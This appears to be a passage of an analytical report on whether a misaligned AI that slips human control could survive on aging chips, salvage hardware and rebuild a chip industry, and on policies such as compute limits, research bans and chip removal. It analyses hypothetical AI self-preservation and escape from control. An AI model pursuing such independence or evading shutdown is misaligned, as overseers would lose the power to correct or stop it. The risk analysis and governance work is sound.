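Disks fail too, and making new ones also takes an industry. Suppose an AI stores three copies of every file on different disks, 10% of disks fail each year, and nobody replaces the lost copies. After ten years, 28% of the files would be gone. If the AI made a new copy after each failure, it would lose almost nothing until it ran short of working disks. Ordinary computers contain disks, so an AI with robots could salvage many more disks than AI chips. Disk failure is therefore a weak reason to expect the AI to depend on people.

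Looking things up works only if the AI knows what to look for. A technician who hears an odd noise from a vacuum pump may remember a similar fault from years ago. A small model with the repair log on disk might never search it, because nothing in its weights connects the noise with the log. It could search widely and read more before it acts, but that takes computation and time.

Much of what chip engineers know is not on any disk, as Heninger pointed out, though an AI that learned it could write it down. The memory needed would depend on the kind of knowledge. A general skill, such as keeping a chemical process stable, might take less memory as training methods improve. The unrelated quirks of a thousand machines would be harder to compress, like founding years. Li's test did not measure which kind is more common in a chip factory. An AI without people would probably find it harder to get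 this knowledge than to store it.

### How far software could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could eventually make AI training about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more efficient. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

The estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning, about 10^24 FLOP. This matches Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s over about 30 years. Before OpenAI had released a GPT-6, Forethought guessed that training one would take 10^29 FLOP. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, the brain would be 10^5 times as efficient at learning.

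Forethought then argues that software could do much better than the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought puts these further gains at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Most of that total comes from the gains beyond the brain, for which the high and low guesses differ by a factor of a million.

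A trillionfold gain would cut a training run of 10^29 FLOP to 10^17, which a GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would finish in about four minutes. With today's methods, 10^17 FLOP is only enough to train a 40-billion-parameter model on about 400,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. An AI trained with so little compute would need a completely different way of acquiring facts, such as copying them from an older model. The estimate may therefore be more plausible for skills than for knowledge.

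It also concerns training. A trillionfold reduction in training compute would not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model by the same factor, and the minimum memory requirement would still apply.

Forethought separately estimates the limits of hardware using Landauer's principle, the physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It calculates that ordinary chips could at best perform about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. At a brain's 20 watts, that limit would allow 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is very likely enough to match the brain. An AI that cannot get new chips can't benefit from these possible hardware improvements. Landauer's principle also doesn't show how many operations a task requires, and no known law of physics sets a minimum number of FLOP for a task such as diagnosing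 a broken pump.

### Possible software and findable software

The brain shows that a physical system can think at a human level on 20 watts, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could find software that matches this on a few GPUs. Carlsmith's estimates are for a computer that already has the right software, and he says such software may be very hard to create. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, while an AI with failing chips might have ten or fifteen years to find the software.

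At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5× a year, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would take 30 years. Even the 10^5 gap between Forethought's imagined GPT-6 and the brain would take more than 12 years to close, and by then fewer than 5% of the chips would still work under the wear-out curve. If research slows as chips fail, efficiency would improve by only about three of Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude, so a lack of research hardware would stop the AI long before any limit on training efficiency did.

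The limits would matter more if research accelerated, as it does in the earlier model when r is 2, because the AI could then reach them before it lost many chips. The AI might also be able to train its successors on very little hardware. Byrnes notes that if a gaming PC can run an AGI, and training one takes only about 20 times as much computation as running it for a year, people could also train one on ordinary PCs. A single PC would need about 20 years, probably longer than it would last, but a hundred could finish in about ten weeks if the work divided evenly among them.

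## Strategic arguments about human leverage

If Byrnes is right that an AI can run on one gaming PC, an AI that lost its chip supply could keep running for as long as a few old graphics cards and solar panels lasted. But more efficient software wouldn't give it the means to make chips, robots or power plants. To become independent of people, the AI would have to start producing chips before too many of its old ones failed.

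### Surviving on old chips and making new ones

On the wear-out curve used earlier, an AI with a hundredfold surplus of chips lasts about 13 years, or nearly 17 if its software becomes 100 times as efficient. If rebuilding a chip industry takes 10 years, the AI succeeds without any efficiency gain. If it takes 15 years, the AI succeeds only with the gain, and if it takes 30, the AI fails either way. If chips instead failed at a constant 9% a year, the AI would need the gain to succeed for any rebuilding time between 49 and 98 years.

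Nobody has a good estimate of the rebuilding time. Forecasts of self-sufficiency give some idea of the difficulty, although they assume that people keep making chips and robots in the meantime. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

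Much of their disagreement is about robots. Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks these robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. Lee gives more weight to the limits of their bodies. A human hand can feel and control very small forces, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be useless in most jobs. Lee concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

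Efficient software would help the AI rebuild as well as survive if Cotra is right, because the AI could give every robot a capable controller. But if Lee is right, the AI could have more controllers than it needed and still be unable to do the physical work.

### The dispute over salvage

Participants on an AI forum debated whether a surviving AI could rebuild. They started from Byrnes's scenario of an AI alone on an empty Earth with a solar panel, and added two robots that salvage chips and panels to run more copies of the AI.

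People who expect salvage to work point out that solar panels can last 30 years, that houses and data centres hold hundreds of millions of GPUs, and that one robot can repair another. Students have built crude, fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

The AI also wouldn't have to copy today's chip industry, which companies have designed to keep costs low. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines in the world. Electron-beam machines are much easier to build and can draw finer circuits, but they are too slow for mass production. An AI with no customers and plenty of time could make up for their slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them.

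The main opponent of this view replied that the grid would collapse within days and power stations would break down within weeks or months. But a solar panel wired directly to a chip does not need a grid. Once the opponent noticed this part of the scenario, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty. They still thought an AI would need time to automate much of the economy before it could do without people.

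Another participant doubted that even ten thousand robots would let an AI survive for more than a few years and eventually make GPUs. A critic answered that there was no reason to expect all the robots to break beyond repair. The critic also thought the AI might have centuries to work, because half of all chips should still function after several decades, especially if unused.

The optimists are right about electricity, but the claim about centuries is much weaker. The critic gave no data for it, and the field records cover chips in use, not chips in storage. Electron beams can draw the circuits, but that is only one of many steps in making chips. The AI would also need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and a way to test the results. Millions of slow machines would need millions of sets of parts and a large workforce to maintain them.

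### From one copy to fifty thousand

The size of that workforce changes how much efficiency helps. Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 servers, each able to run one copy, and the servers fail along the same wear-out curve as the chips. The table shows how long the AI could keep a given number of copies running, assuming it achieves each efficiency gain in time.

| Copies needed | No efficiency gain | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain |
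|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 years | 18.1 years | 19.2 years |
| 5,000 | 7.1 years | 11.5 years | 13.9 years |
| 50,000 | Too few servers from the start | 7.1 years | 11.5 years |

An AI that only wants to keep one copy running has nearly 17 years without any improvement, and a hundredfold gain adds less than two and a half. For an AI that needs 5,000 copies to direct machines, the same gain nearly doubles the time available. If rebuilding took 12 years with that workforce, a tenfold gain would fall just short and a hundredfold gain would be enough. An AI that needs 50,000 copies can't even begin without better software. (Real servers can handle many tasks at once, which has the same effect in this table as an efficiency gain.)

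Efficiency gains therefore help an AI that needs many working copies more than one that only needs a single copy to survive, as long as the copies have machines to direct. With a hundredfold gain, the 10,000 servers could at first run a million copies. If the AI had only 5,000 robots and each needed one copy to direct it, the other 995,000 copies would have no robot. They could design parts or plan repairs, which might help the AI build robots sooner, but they could not carry ore or replace a pump.

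The robots would wear out too. If each lasted five years on average, the AI would have to build 1,000 a year to keep 5,000 working. If each needed a repair every week, like the one with the bad elbow, the AI would have to make more than 700 repairs a day.

Lee adds that the work is scattered across the world. If the AI needs material from a mine in Chile, it needs a body at that mine to do whatever the mining equipment can't. Smaller models would help a little, because a robot could run one on its own computer instead of depending on a distant data centre. But the AI would still have to get a robot to Chile and maintain it.

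### Efficiency gains for people

While people survive and keep their own chips, better algorithms help them too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives a better model to anyone who keeps spending the same amount. By the time a small group can train last year's best model, the largest developers have usually trained a stronger one.

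Suppose a misaligned AI holds 10,000 GPUs and people hold a million. If both adopt a method that is ten times as efficient, the AI has the equivalent of 100,000 of the original GPUs and people have the equivalent of 10 million. People still have 100 times as much computing power as the AI.

People can also replace their chips. If their computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, and the AI's chips wore out along the usual curve, the ratio of their capacity to the AI's would rise from 100 to about 50,000 in five years. Capacity may not keep growing that fast, but the ratio would still rise as the AI's chips failed. People could use this advantage for defence, for example by having stronger models find weaknesses in important software before the misaligned AI could exploit them.

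Efficiency gains cancel out only if both sides have the same methods. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their discoveries secret, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to publish its own.

Extra computing power may also stop helping. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement has almost no value. MIT IDE (2026) expects diminishing returns to let "meek" models, trained with modest resources, approach the performance of the best ones. Pilz and colleagues argue that the side with more chips could still run more copies, or faster ones. That helps only if people can trust those copies. If their best model is the misaligned one, running more copies of it for defence could make things worse.

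Byrnes rejects the comparison with better-equipped rivals for another reason. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that some dangers depend on an AI's absolute capabilities. If an AI can cause a pandemic, the existence of a more capable AI elsewhere doesn't by itself protect anyone. The people who control the stronger AI may fail to cooperate, may find defence much harder than attack, or may not try. Byrnes compares this to the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though many capable people and powerful institutions could have worked on the problem. Pilz and colleagues partly agree, since they think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

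To rebuild a chip industry, a misaligned AI would need the skills and machines to make working chips, which don't depend on how many GPUs people have. It would also need to be strong enough relative to people to keep them from stopping it, and a chip factory would give them a large, fixed target for years. People's larger stock of chips should therefore matter more against an AI that is trying to rebuild than against one that only wants to do damage.

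### Why algorithmic progress is hard to undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI development, and judges how reversible each would be. He rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse and algorithmic progress as "almost impossible". Governments can confiscate chips or buy them back, but they can't make thousands of people forget a published method.

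*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan that Barnett wants to keep possible. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and allow clusters larger than 16 H100s (or the equivalent) only at monitored sites.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits without anyone having to approve the change. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 16 H100s would need about five years for today's 10^24 FLOP run. After three years of this progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in just over two months. If progress is slower on small training budgets, the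 limits would last longer but still weaken.

Restraining inference is harder than restraining training because governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about 1 TB, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines. According to Barnett, nobody has worked out how a developer could prove to another government that it had deleted every copy.

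Limits on training could come too late to contain a misaligned AI that already exists, because it can run its current weights on existing chips without any more training. If it can do AI research, rules that apply to human researchers also become much less effective, because the AI can look for better algorithms itself.

### Proposals to limit efficiency research

Some writers want governments to restrict algorithm research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that steady algorithmic progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on consumer computers, that a sudden advance like the Transformer could do the same with little warning, and that an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

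Some argue that governments could verify a ban on algorithmic efficiency research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It predicts that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. The percentage is a guess, and even if it is right, the few people who ignored the ban might be enough to make a major advance. If 10,000 people could do the research, ten would continue, and the Transformer paper had only eight authors. But those ten would have to work without normal funding or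 an open exchange of ideas.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments hold back algorithmic progress, so AI improves mainly through more computing power, and all research is public.

A critic in the online discussion wanted nearly the opposite, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. The critic feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant asked how an agreement could survive if both governments knew of such an algorithm and each could use it secretly.

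One forum commenter doubts that governments could enforce limits on algorithms. In their example, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and some academics notice that the AI also seems slightly smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are busy with other complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, rivals have probably copied the method. The commenter expects such rules to slow progress by no more than a factor of two.

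Even a slowdown of that size would affect how many chips a misaligned AI needs. At 2.5× a year, five years of progress would cut computing needs nearly a hundredfold. At half that pace, the same cut would take ten years, and the first five would bring only a tenfold reduction. If an AI lost its chip supply after five years, it would need about ten times as many chips per copy as it would have without the rules.

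The same commenter trusts governments much more to control GPUs and lithography machines, because they are physical objects. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, the AI Futures Project agrees that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce than its own plan. A limit would also address a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the scenario's growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly use it to make AI more capable if the agreement collapsed. A misaligned AI that seized the chips would benefit too, because having ten times as many chips extends its survival exactly as much as a tenfold efficiency gain.

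The AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments agree to dismantle advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which only a few companies own. He warns that this will become less effective the longer governments wait, because chips and the technology for making them will spread. Freely available models will also become more capable, so any hardware that governments miss will be more dangerous.

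Ending production without removing existing chips would take effect slowly. Half the stock would still work after about seven years on the wear-out curve, or after about 23 years if 3% of chips failed each year. Scher and colleagues think that if governments removed both the chips and the factories, a country might take a decade or more to build the AI infrastructure it needed. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips and monitor them, because they want people to go on using today's AI.

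Removing chips works only if governments find nearly all of them. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. One percent of the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs that existed at the end of 2025 would be 34,000, more than the 30,000 in the example at the start.

### Timing and control of the hardware

If people control the power supply and the buildings, they can switch an AI off in minutes, however long its chips would have lasted. Efficiency weakens this control only by letting the AI run in more places. Control over replacement chips matters most when the AI has secured its own power and sites but people still run the chip factories. They can refuse to supply new chips, but this may take years to have much effect, and more efficient software could add years more.

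People might also be unwilling to use the leverage they have. Barnett expects businesses, armed forces and ordinary people to depend more on AI as it improves, which would give everyone more to lose from restraint. He also warns that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may lose the option to act before they realize they have waited too long.

The number of people an AI needs also matters. Cotra guessed tens of millions. Even ten million is about one person in 800, and an AI would struggle to coerce or persuade that many. Cotra thinks that if an AI needed only a thousand people, or one in eight million, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could become a serious danger. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low soon, because machines may do 99% of a job and still need a person nearby for the rest.

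Robots and automated factories would reduce this number much more than efficient algorithms would. Cotra expects the shortage of AI chips to push companies to automate chip production, while Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable. If companies automate it, a misaligned AI could take over factories that already run with few people. It would have much less to rebuild, and the lifespan of its old chips would matter less.
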